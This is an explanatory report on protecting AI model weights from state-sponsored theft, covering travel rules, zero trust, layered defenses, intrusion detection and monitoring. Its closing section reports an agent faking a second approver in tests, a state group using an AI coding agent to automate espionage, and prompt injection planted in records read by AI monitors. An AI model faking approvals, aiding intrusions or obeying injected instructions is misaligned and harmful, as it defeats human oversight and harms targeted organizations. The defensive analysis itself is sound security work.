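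China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, lets state security officers inspect the electronic devices of people and organizations relevant to their work. They need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, but not from a court. Rules in force since July 2024 allow on-the-spot inspections in urgent cases, with the same approval. The Ministry of State Security has said it will not check ordinary travelers' phones on arrival, but a researcher from a leading AI company may not count as one. The law also allows the authorities to stop suspected spies from leaving the country.

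In both countries, the safest device to hand over is one with almost nothing on it.

### A trip from start to finish

RAND's SL3 and SL4 lists don't include a travel procedure. The procedure below could suit an engineer who is allowed to copy the weights and has to attend a week-long conference in Shanghai.

**Before departure**

1. The engineer reports the trip two weeks ahead. The security team rates the risk by what the state can do at its borders and on its networks, and by what the engineer can access. For a low-risk country, the engineer might take the usual work phone and a Chromebook.
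2. For Shanghai, the team lends the engineer a new phone and a Chromebook, fully updated, with Lockdown Mode or Android's Advanced Protection turned on. They contain only the slides, travel documents and a few contacts.
3. The engineer gets a temporary email account and a separate security key. The usual keys stay in the office safe.
4. The access system suspends the engineer's rights to the weights, source code and approval tool. Nobody can then force the engineer to use those rights abroad, and colleagues in the office handle any approvals.

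**During the trip**

1. The engineer keeps both devices at hand, even at dinner, and doesn't rely on the hotel safe. The devices are switched off at the border and overnight. Until someone enters the passcode after a restart, most of a phone's data stays encrypted.
2. The engineer refuses borrowed chargers, free USB sticks, and requests to install an app or lend the phone to someone. Private phones stay at home.
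3. If an officer demands a device, the engineer does not lie or resist. The engineer asks what authority the officer is using, notes the time and place, and calls the company's 24-hour security number as soon as possible. The number is on a paper card, along with the numbers of a local lawyer and the engineer's embassy.
4. After any inspection out of sight, the engineer stops using the device.

**After the return**

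1. The engineer hands in both devices before connecting them to any company or home network. The security team examines them for spyware, then wipes them. It destroys any device that an officer or a stranger has handled.
2. The team closes the temporary account, cancels the security key, ends all sessions, and replaces any other password the engineer typed during the trip.
3. The engineer tells the team about unusual contacts, including flattering job offers. Only then does the system restore access.

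Finding no malware on a device is not enough reason to reuse it where it can reach the weights, because malware like that used against Kaspersky can disappear when the device restarts. The procedure is affordable for the people who matter most, those with direct access to the weights. If all 170 people allowed such access under RAND's ceilings took two high-risk trips a year, and the company destroyed $1,000 of equipment per person per trip, the cost would be $340,000 a year.

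The greater drawback is inconvenience. The engineer cannot fix an urgent problem from Shanghai, so a developer needs enough trained staff to cover for people who are away. If it makes exceptions for its most senior people, it exposes the travelers a state would most like to search.

### How far the rules should reach

Attackers increasingly target staff outside the office. The News International's *Google warns of state-sponsored cyberattacks targeting defense sector employees* describes a group linked to China that used details such as an employee's children and location to write convincing emails. A Google analyst said such attacks are harder to detect on employees' personal systems, outside the corporate network. Relatives can be targets too. The FBI (2025) warned that impostors posing as senior U.S. officials had contacted officials' family members and acquaintances.

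RAND's option at SL3 is to keep personal phones off the company network. This is less intrusive than installing monitoring software on them, which would let the company see messages about health, family and politics that have nothing to do with the weights. The company can provide work phones and ban work accounts on private ones. It can also pay an outside laboratory to check private devices for employees who ask, if the laboratory agrees to tell the company nothing about their contents. RAND reserves bodyguards and similar personal protection for SL5.

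Travel rules can also restrict employees' personal lives. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Taking passports might reduce the risk of recruitment abroad, but it would also drive staff away and create grievances that a foreign service could exploit.

Nationality is the hardest part to handle fairly. A state may have more leverage over someone whose parents live in that country, and RAND lists threats to family as a method of extortion. But most people with foreign relatives are not working for a foreign state, and a state can also recruit citizens with no ties to it. The U.S. Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had treated researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. U.S. law also bars employers from setting different working conditions because of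 national origin.

Rules should therefore depend on a person's access and destination, and everyone who makes the trip should get the same loan devices and have the same access rights suspended. Some travelers still need individual advice. For example, China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so a Chinese-born American may not get help from the U.S. embassy after an arrest. The company should explain this risk and let the employee decline the trip without harm to their career.

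Technical design can make many personal rules unnecessary. If nobody can copy the weights remotely or alone, the company has less reason to ask whom employees are dating or where they vacation. Technical design protects research ideas less well, because people remember them. Before the Shanghai conference, the engineer's team still has to agree on which unpublished results the engineer may discuss.

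## Zero trust and independent layers of defense

Loan devices and travel rules reduce the number of laptops a state compromises, but it will still compromise some. On a traditional office network, one compromised laptop makes it easier for an intruder to reach other machines, because a firewall keeps outsiders out but the machines inside largely trust one another. A zero trust network doesn't trust a machine just because it is inside, and checks the user, device and circumstances of each request. RAND requires zero trust at SL4 and also requires four independent layers of defense.

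### One request, step by step

NIST describes the standard design in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), also known as SP 800-207. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. A policy enforcement point, usually a gateway in front of the resource, carries out the decision. Suppose a researcher wants to open the records of last night's training run:

1. A program on the researcher's laptop catches the request and sends it to the decision point.
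2. The decision point collects what it knows about the account, the login method, the laptop's updates and software, the time and place, and the researcher's usual behavior.
3. It compares this with the rules for those records and logs its decision.
4. If the answer is yes, it creates a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open a path from this laptop to this server.
5. The laptop and the gateway set up an encrypted connection. The gateway closes it when the work ends or the decision point withdraws its approval.

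The decision point and the gateways communicate over a separate channel that ordinary machines cannot reach directly. The records server accepts connections only through its gateway, so an intruder scanning the office network may not find it. A user who has permission to read the records must make a new request to read the source code.

However, the checking stops at the gateway. NIST recommends making the area behind it as small as possible, comparing it to an airport's departure area, where everyone who has passed security is trusted. If one gateway protects a whole data center, an intruder who gets past it may be able to move among all the servers inside. A large weight enclave therefore needs internal barriers as well, though the heavy traffic of a training run makes them hard to add.

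### Where the idea came from

The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was arguing in 2004 against trusting machines based on their network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at Forrester, a research company. The best-known early system is Google's BeyondCorp. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the system to Operation Aurora, the Chinese intrusion of 2009.

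Google (2019) dates the rethink to 2011 and does not mention Aurora. It attributes the change to more employees working outside the office, contractors who needed only a few internal systems, and staff who regularly brought compromised laptops inside the firewall. Aurora was probably one of several reasons.

The first BeyondCorp paper, Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp* (2014), describes removing the privileged internal network. Most of the basics took several years to put in place, and Google found that bad records about employees and devices led to wrong access decisions. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe the internal rollout as a success, though both are Google executives judging their own company's work.

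### What "Optimal" asks for

RAND takes the SL4 requirement from CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), which has four stages and covers identity, devices, networks, applications and data. SL4 requires at least the last stage, "Optimal". The table condenses four of the model's many rows.

| | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logins** | Passwords or a second factor | A second factor, plus checks such as location | Phishing-resistant logins begin | Phishing-resistant checks continue after login |
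| **Access rights** | Permanent, with periodic review | Rights expire | Rights last for one session and fit the task | Automated, just in time and no broader than the task |
| **Devices** | Little knowledge of their condition | Devices report their own condition | The organization verifies it at first access | It verifies continuously, and current risk affects access |
| **Network** | A few large zones | Critical systems get their own zones | More systems do | Small boundaries around applications; connections open only when needed |

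A laptop that becomes unsafe should lose access immediately, not at the next login. The developer needs a nearly live inventory of every device and virtual machine, and each service needs its own rules about what may connect to it. The same applies to accounts that programs use. Old equipment, such as a printer or network switch, is a common obstacle because it may be unable to report its condition. CISA expects the transition to zero trust to take years.

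"Optimal" is also hard to use as a pass/fail standard. CISA calls its maturity model a general guide, not a strict set of requirements. The model also leaves out incident response and the specifics of logging, so two developers with very different systems could both claim to have reached the top stage.

Parts of it even conflict with what a weight enclave needs. At the top stage, an organization integrates its user directories across all partners and environments "as appropriate" and automates the creation of all accounts. The enclave instead needs a separate login system whose users register their keys in person. A developer can reasonably read "as appropriate" as excluding the enclave, and an assessor should not mark the developer down for doing so.

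### How it fares against a state

The best argument for zero trust is that one stolen login gives an intruder less access. A CISA (2024) exercise gives some support for this. Testers simulated a long-term state operation against a federal agency without warning its defenders. They took over one part of the network through an unpatched web server, but could not move into the Windows part because they had no credentials for it. They then got into the Windows part by phishing, found an administrator's unprotected credentials, and took over everything there. The exercise supports keeping credentials separate more than it supports a complete zero-trust design, which the agency did not have.

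Zero trust doesn't stop an intruder who steals the right account. In NIST's example, someone with a personnel officer's login and laptop may still be able to open the employee database. At an AI developer, intruders would focus on the few people with access to the weights.

They would also target the systems that control access. According to NIST, an administrator who can edit the decision point's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, and a compromised decision point could allow access that the rules forbid. A thief could also use the tool for writing the rules to see which accounts are worth stealing. The decision point relies on the identity provider for information about users, so it can approve a request based on a forged login.

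The gateways are also exposed because they must accept connections from machines that are not yet trusted and run complicated software that may itself contain zero-days.

### MITRE: the entrance as the way in

MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the U.S. government and maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of intruders' methods. In 2024, it found a state group in NERVE, its unclassified research network. MITRE attributes the intrusion to China. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack* gives most of the dates:

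1. **December 31, 2023:** The group exploited two zero-days in Ivanti Connect Secure, the appliance that let staff into the network from outside.
2. **January 4:** It began exploring NERVE through hijacked logins. By taking over the sessions of people who had already logged in, it avoided the second login factor.
3. **January 5:** Using a compromised administrator account, it gained control of the VMware software that ran NERVE's virtual machines.
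4. **January 7:** It installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on hidden virtual machines, which could reach both the internet and the network that administrators used.
5. **January 19:** It copied data out, nine days after the Ivanti flaws became public.
6. **February and March:** It tried to move to other systems and failed.
7. **April:** MITRE discovered the intrusion.

A management console may not show every virtual machine running on its hosts. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) explains that the group created the hidden machines directly on the host computers, so they did not appear in the central inventory. MITRE's detection script compares the official list of virtual machines with those actually running. Gateways between virtual machines would be a weak barrier to an intruder who controls their host, so an enclave should not share its hosts or its console with anything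 else.

MITRE (2024) said it had followed all the advice from Ivanti and the U.S. government, and that this was "clearly not enough". The same campaign compromised more than 1,700 organizations. MITRE's remedies include zero trust with micro-segmentation, which divides a network into many small zones. This would have made it harder for the intruders to move from the appliance to VMware, but the underlying problem would remain because a zero trust gateway is also an entrance that can have flaws. MITRE benefited from keeping NERVE separate, since it found no sign that the intruders had reached its main corporate network.

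In February 2024, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and its partners advised Ivanti's customers to consider whether to keep using the gateways. Later cases suggest that the problem isn't limited to Ivanti. In September 2025, CISA issued an emergency directive about Cisco firewalls because intruders were using zero-days to plant changes that survived restarts and updates.

A December 2025 joint advisory by CISA, the NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre described another case in which Chinese state hackers used BRICKSTORM, this time inside one organization from April 2024 until at least September 2025. They gained access to both the VMware console, which managed the virtual machines, and an AD FS server, which authenticated users. They also exported cryptographic keys from the AD FS server.

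Official guidance has begun to treat gateways themselves as a security risk. In February 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to replace firewalls, routers and similar devices that their makers no longer support. Replacing them prevents many easy attacks, but the Ivanti and Cisco campaigns both used zero-days in supported products.

### Four layers for one enclave

RAND assumes that a state will have many zero-days, so it raises the number of independent layers from two at SL3 to four at SL4. The following illustrative set of layers could suit a research enclave. The table shows which layers three kinds of thief would have to defeat.

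| Layer | Remote intruder | Malicious update on an enclave server | Technician with a hidden drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry gateway** with its own login system and hardware keys | Must defeat it | Already inside | Already inside |
| **Fixed-function interface** that accepts only simple requests | Must defeat it | Can disguise weights as answers | Doesn't use it |
| **Encryption in use**, with keys only for approved code | Must defeat it | Must defeat it, unless the update is part of the approved code | Must defeat it, perhaps with a cheap physical attack |
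| **Hardware output cap** | Must defeat it | Must defeat it | Doesn't use it |

The set of controls provides four layers against the remote intruder, at most two against the malicious update, and one weak layer against the technician. Guards and searches would add protection against the technician but not against the other two. A claim of "four independent layers" therefore means little unless the developer specifies which attacker they apply to. An enclave that serves customers has weaker protection because it cannot use a strict output cap.

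### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose each layer fails against one operation in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that the thief takes over a component that all four share, such as a console from which administrators configure everything. The chance of theft becomes

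0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201, or about 1 in 50.

The shared component makes theft about 200 times more likely. Over ten independent operations, it raises the chance of at least one success from 0.1 percent to about 18 percent.

| Number of layers | Nothing shared | 2 percent chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 34 |
| Four | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Five | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 50 |

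Two independent layers protect the weights better here than four that share a weakness. Adding a fifth layer would barely reduce the total risk, whereas halving the risk from the shared weakness would nearly halve it. A developer in this position should spend its money on separating its existing layers by giving them different administrators, suppliers and login systems, although staff will then have more products to learn and update.

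Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because some intruders are more skilled than others. Suppose half of all operations have a 19 percent chance of beating each layer and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance of beating all four layers is about 1 in 1,500, with nearly all of that risk coming from the skilled half. If every operation had a 10 percent chance against each layer, it would be 1 in 10,000.

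### Testing one layer at a time

Testing the whole system at once can miss broken layers, because one working layer is enough to stop the testers. RAND therefore has the testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer does.

Nobody should switch off defenses around real weights, so the developer needs a replica of the enclave with a dummy file of the same size. For each test, the team starts with whatever it would have gained by defeating the other layers:

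- **Entry gateway:** The testers control every office account and laptop, and the dummy weights inside are unencrypted.
- **Interface:** They have a valid login and may send any request, with no cap on the output.
- **Encryption:** They control the server's operating system.
- **Output cap:** They hold the readable file and control every server in the enclave.

One broken layer is reason to fail the whole system, even when three other layers would have stopped a real thief. A developer that tolerates the broken layer has less protection than it planned for, and the next zero-day may remove another layer.

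A pass is meaningful only if the testers are skilled. RAND asks for a well-funded outside team with access to the design, the source code and employees' logins. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a layer works, because a layer that fails one time in ten will pass a single test 90 percent of the time. A developer would need 29 different attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below one in ten (0.9²⁹ is just under 5 percent). Confirming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the whole system would take about 30,000 attempts, more than any developer could run. The overall figure therefore depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently, which tests of individual layers don't measure.

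A second kind of test checks whether the layers are independent. The developer leaves every layer on and gives the testers control of one component at a time, choosing components that several layers may depend on, such as the main identity provider, the virtual-machine console or a supplier's update server. If control of one component gets the testers through two layers, those layers count as one against an attacker who can reach that component. Drills that try to send data out of the enclave are a separate check.

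### How far RAND's experts disagreed

Passing all these tests would not settle a disagreement among RAND's experts. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system would much hinder a top-priority operation.

Part of this disagreement may come from different estimates of how often a single weakness defeats every layer. Someone who thinks this is rare might put the chance of theft with SL3's two layers at about 1 in 100 and consider two more an unnecessary expense. Someone who expects the strongest states to find such a weakness half the time would put the chance at 50 percent or more, however many layers the developer adds. RAND did not ask its experts for such estimates, so this is only one possible explanation.

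The pessimists' view is not an argument against building SL4, because SL4 covers only standard operations. If the optimists are right, a developer could stop at SL3 instead of building SL4, and avoid the enclave's special hardware, larger security team and slower research. A developer can test this by having an SL4 test team attack a finished SL3 system, one layer at a time. If the team gets through either of the two layers, SL3 is not enough.

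## Detecting theft before it finishes

Thieves who get through every layer still have to move the weights out, and that takes time. The developer can stop them as long as

detection time + response time < effective weight size ÷ output rate

Detection time runs from the first stolen byte to the alert, and response time runs from the alert until the connection ends. The table shows how long it takes to copy a 1 TB file and weights with an effective size of 100 GB.

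| Way out | 1 TB | 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| SL4's example cap of 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |

At 10 gigabits a second, the thief could finish before an analyst had read the alert, so only an automatic cutoff would help. At 100 megabits a second, the night shift would have about two hours to notice, decide and act, but only the output cap leaves time for an investigation.

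### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of a Google-owned incident-response company, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was nine days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 25 when an outsider, such as the police or a security company, reported it.

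These medians understate how long an intrusion to steal model weights would go undetected. In 14 percent of cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, typically through a ransom note, which a spy has no reason to send. The median for espionage intrusions was 122 days, and about 6 percent of all the intrusions lasted more than a year.

The sample also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true times are probably longer. It covers only organizations that Mandiant helped, which could distort the figures in either direction. For example, a company that catches an intruder within an hour may not need outside help.

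Some state groups stay hidden much longer than 122 days. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report in *Another BRICKSTORM* that China-linked groups using the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which was also found at MITRE, went undetected for 393 days on average. A few very long cases can raise an average more than a median, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 122-day median.

The groups hid the backdoor on network appliances and virtual-machine hosts that security teams rarely watch and that cannot run ordinary detection software, and they logged in with real credentials. In at least two cases, they copied whole virtual machines, such as identity servers and password vaults. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside never ran. In other cases, they downloaded code repositories through the company's normal web page.

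Breakout time is the time from an intruder's entry on one machine to their first move to another. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that it averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruders began taking data out within four minutes.

Those figures come from the intrusions CrowdStrike observed, and criminals gain more from speed than spies do. The group inside MITRE's network waited 19 days before copying data out. But a state group could move as fast as the criminals if it found a quick way to get data out, so a developer can't count on having days to detect the thief exploring the network.

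### The output rate each dwell time allows

A cautious developer should assume that copying starts on the day of entry and continues until discovery. The table makes this assumption for an effective weight size of 100 GB and allows one day for the response.

| Time to discovery | Where the figure comes from | Highest safe output rate | Loss under the 50 GB-a-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Mandiant's median for all intrusions | 6.7 GB a day | 2 GB |
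| 25 days | Mandiant's median when an outsider reports it | 3.8 GB a day | 4 GB |
| 122 days | Mandiant's median for espionage | 813 MB a day | 17 GB |
| 393 days | Average for BRICKSTORM | 254 MB a day | 54 GB |
| 5 years | A very long intrusion | 55 MB a day | 250 GB |

SL4's example cap would therefore hold against an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, with almost a factor of two to spare, but not against the longest ones. To hold for five years, the cap would need to be about 20 GB a year. Basing the cap on the median intrusion length would be a mistake, because half of intrusions last longer.

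Attackers also keep the data they copied before they were removed, so a group that leaves with 54 GB needs only the other 46 GB when it returns. Storm-0558 tried to regain access to its victims' mail almost immediately after losing it. After a partial theft, the developer should lower the cap on every enclave that holds the same weights.

Defenders have far less time to detect theft from an enclave that serves customers. In the earlier example of a service producing a million tokens a second, a compromised server could send out 100 GB in 13 hours. Defenders of such an enclave have to detect theft by checking the model's answers.

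### Logs that an intruder cannot erase

Intruders who control a server can usually delete its logs. SL4 therefore requires hardware that prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs. RAND's example is a data diode, a one-way link to a separate network with no other connections. A common design is an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder in the enclave can block new log entries or send false ones, but can't change entries that have already arrived.

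Because nothing comes back over the link, the sender can't confirm that an entry arrived. It should number the entries and send each one more than once. The log network can then raise an alarm if a number is missing or the entries stop. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* also recommends alerts for logs that end unexpectedly, because an attacker may have switched them off.

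An intruder could send weights out of the enclave over the logging link by writing pieces of them into log entries, and a link fast enough for detailed logs would carry far more data than the cap allows. The log network therefore belongs inside the guarded area, under the same ban on devices and drives. Only short alerts need to leave, perhaps over an alarm line that can send nothing except a code number.

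The developer must also keep logs for longer than an intruder might stay. Mandiant describes 90 days of retention as standard, and in many BRICKSTORM cases the records of the break-in had expired before anyone looked. A theft at SL4's example cap could take two years, so 90 days of logs would cover only the last eighth. Storing logs for five years is practical, since an enclave that produces 10 GB a day would fill about 18 TB, which fits on a few drives.

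### A short list of permitted behavior

At SL3, the developer looks for unusual activity, such as a jump in traffic, a very long connection, or large amounts of output that isn't readable text. RAND also requires the developer to total each user's activity over many small sessions, and all users' activity at any given time, because a thief may spread the theft over many sessions or accounts.

SL4 reverses the approach by requiring all communications to match a short list of well-understood behaviors. Anything else raises an alert. Staff investigate each alert, then either add the behavior to the list or treat it as a breach. An entry might allow the gateway to send the model prompts of up to 100 KB, but only while a user is logged in.

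This is practical for a research enclave because a fixed-function interface permits so little. RAND says it may not be feasible for all of a company's systems. The list can also weaken over time, because busy staff will be tempted to approve whatever keeps setting off the alarm. Additions should require the same two-person approval and waiting period as changes to the interface code.

The list doesn't catch weights hidden in ordinary answers, so the enclave still needs the output cap and the checks on answers.

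### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company's monitor examines a million communications a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, giving staff 1,000 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 250 hours a day, or the full-time work of 44 people. If a real theft produces ten alerts in a year, only about one alert in 36,500 is real, so the analyst who opens it will expect another false alarm.

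An enclave might have only 10,000 communications a day, all of a few fixed kinds. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff get one false alarm a day and can investigate it properly. With the same ten real alerts a year, about one alert in 38 is real. Most of this improvement comes from having less traffic to watch, and the rest from a more accurate monitor.

Large monitoring services have to set aside most of their leads. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) says its hunting team analyzes 7 trillion events a day from customers' systems. These produce 14 million leads a day but only about 36,000 notices to customers a year, or one for every 142,000 leads. Nobody can know how many of the leads the team set aside were real intrusions.

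Ignoring minor alerts to save work is unsafe because some criminals specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time for this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so an alert about ordinary malware may be the only warning of a more serious attack.

### Decoys and compromise checks

A decoy, or honeypot, is something that only an intruder has reason to touch. RAND's example at SL3 is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. Opening the file sets off an alarm. SL4 calls for high-quality, heavily monitored decoys, and most employees shouldn't know which ones exist.

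RAND calls honeypots controversial and says many experts consider them ineffective. A careful intruder may read staff mail to learn where the real weights are and never come across the fake ones. Convincing fakes also take work because they need a plausible size, name and history of use. But they produce few false alarms once the developer has excluded backup and search programs, so even a small chance of catching someone may justify the effort.

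Fake credentials may work better than fake weights because intruders collect credentials whether or not they know where the weights are. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders apparently used a tool that extracted every credential from a company's password vault. A fake administrator login in that vault would have been stolen with the rest, and any attempt to use it would have raised an alarm.

SL4 also requires continual compromise assessment, a search for signs that an intruder is already inside. It covers every server and employee device with access, and RAND suggests hiring companies such as Mandiant or CrowdStrike. A related check at SL3 compares the running software with a "gold image", a protected copy of the software as it should be. A mismatch may come from an intruder or a mistake, and RAND recommends fixing it either way.

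Both checks have gaps. The BRICKSTORM groups installed one tool entirely in the memory of a running server, so comparing the server's files would have missed it. In several cases, they had removed the backdoor from a system, and investigators found it only in old backups. Yoder and colleagues therefore recommend scanning backups and making a full inventory of appliances, including ones that staff meant to retire. They also suggest watching for appliances that contact unfamiliar internet addresses or log in to Windows computers, because uncompromised appliances rarely do either.

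### Drills that measure detection time

In blue-dye testing, a program inside the enclave keeps trying to reach the internet. This tests both the isolation and the monitoring. If the program's message arrives, the enclave has an open route. If the message doesn't arrive but nobody notices the attempt, the isolation worked but the monitoring failed.

A different number in each message would let the team match attempts with alerts and calculate the delay. The developer would then know its own detection time for these attempts instead of relying on Mandiant's medians. The test program should have no access to the weights and should go through the same review as other enclave software, or an intruder could use it to send data out.

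Such a program repeats the same methods, so a human team has to look for new ones. The team might try the management controller, the messages that servers exchange to set their clocks, or a diagnostic file sent to a vendor. The developer then closes every route the team finds.

Outside red teams, which imitate real attackers, test whether an intruder could get that far. RAND suggests staffing them with people from groups such as Google's Project Zero, which finds serious software flaws. SL4 requires the team to have experience with foreign intelligence services. This matters for detection because a team that knows only criminal methods may work too quickly and conspicuously to be a fair test. Mandiant recommends timing how long the defenders take to detect and respond.

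A full drill could start without warning at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The team sends a dummy file out of a replica of the enclave, and the replica's alerts go to the staff on duty. An observer records when the alert appears, when someone reads it and when the connection goes dead. If this takes six hours, that is fast enough under SL4's example cap and for the customer-serving enclave, which has 13 hours, but far too slow for an uncapped 100-megabit line.

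### The people on duty

SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people. Keeping one monitoring seat filled day and night takes 168 hours a week, which means at least five people once leave and illness are included. Three seats, one each for the enclave, the company's other systems and the building, would take 15 people. The rest of the team has to build controls, review code, hunt for intruders and run drills. SL4 also requires at least ten people with hands-on experience of state intrusions, but filling just two seats around the clock would take all ten.

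The people on duty need permission to disconnect the enclave without first getting an executive's approval. RAND says the team should have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises on security, and this is a good use of it. Disconnecting a research enclave by mistake loses a few hours of work, but disconnecting one that serves customers causes an outage, so managers will want a second opinion first. The developer should decide in advance how long getting that opinion may take and include it in the response time.

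The team also has to assume that the intruder is watching the response. At one victim, the group installed another copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months later. Investigators need phones and accounts outside the company's systems, and they have to keep searching after the intruder seems to have gone.

### AI on both sides

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that they breached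 a small number of their targets.

The main account of this campaign comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers sent their requests to its servers. It would not see the requests of attackers who ran an open model, or stolen weights, on their own machines.

Other evidence suggests that AI was not yet behind most breaches in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. CrowdStrike studied attacks in the first half of 2026 on flaws with published, working attack code, and 88 percent came within 48 hours of the code's publication. But SL3 gives production systems seven days to install critical updates. CrowdStrike expects advanced AI to shorten the time to attack further.

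AI can help a thief find a way in and reach the weights sooner, so the developer has less chance of noticing before copying starts. Because AI can't make a slow cable carry more data, the output cap becomes more valuable as attacks speed up. But AI could also make long thefts easier by managing them for years at little cost. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent faked a second approver, which suggests that AI-run attacks will also target the approval system for raising the cap.

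Defenders can use AI to read records that people don't have time to read. Anthropic plans to have AI search central records of its development work for security threats as well as insider threats, a goal it calls "eyes on everything." The deadline is January 1, 2027, and the goal was still open when Anthropic updated its roadmap on October 19, 2026. A second goal with the same deadline, automated attack investigations, targets customers who misuse Anthropic's products rather than intruders in its network.

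Anthropic has met a related goal of building an automated red team. It matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with earlier bug bounties (contests that pay people to find flaws), and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. However, these comparisons involved the filters that block help with biological weapons, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would find a way out of an enclave.

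AI monitoring has two particular problems at an AI company. First, the company's own agents create noise. CrowdStrike reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of people. Second, an attacker can write instructions to the monitoring model into the records it reads. CrowdStrike reports that attackers have already planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organizations, mostly to steal credentials and cryptocurrency.

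A monitoring model should be able to raise an alert about the enclave but not dismiss one. Fixed rules should determine when to cut the connection automatically. If the enclave produces only one false alarm a day, people can check every alert and leave the monitoring model to search the rest of the company's records.
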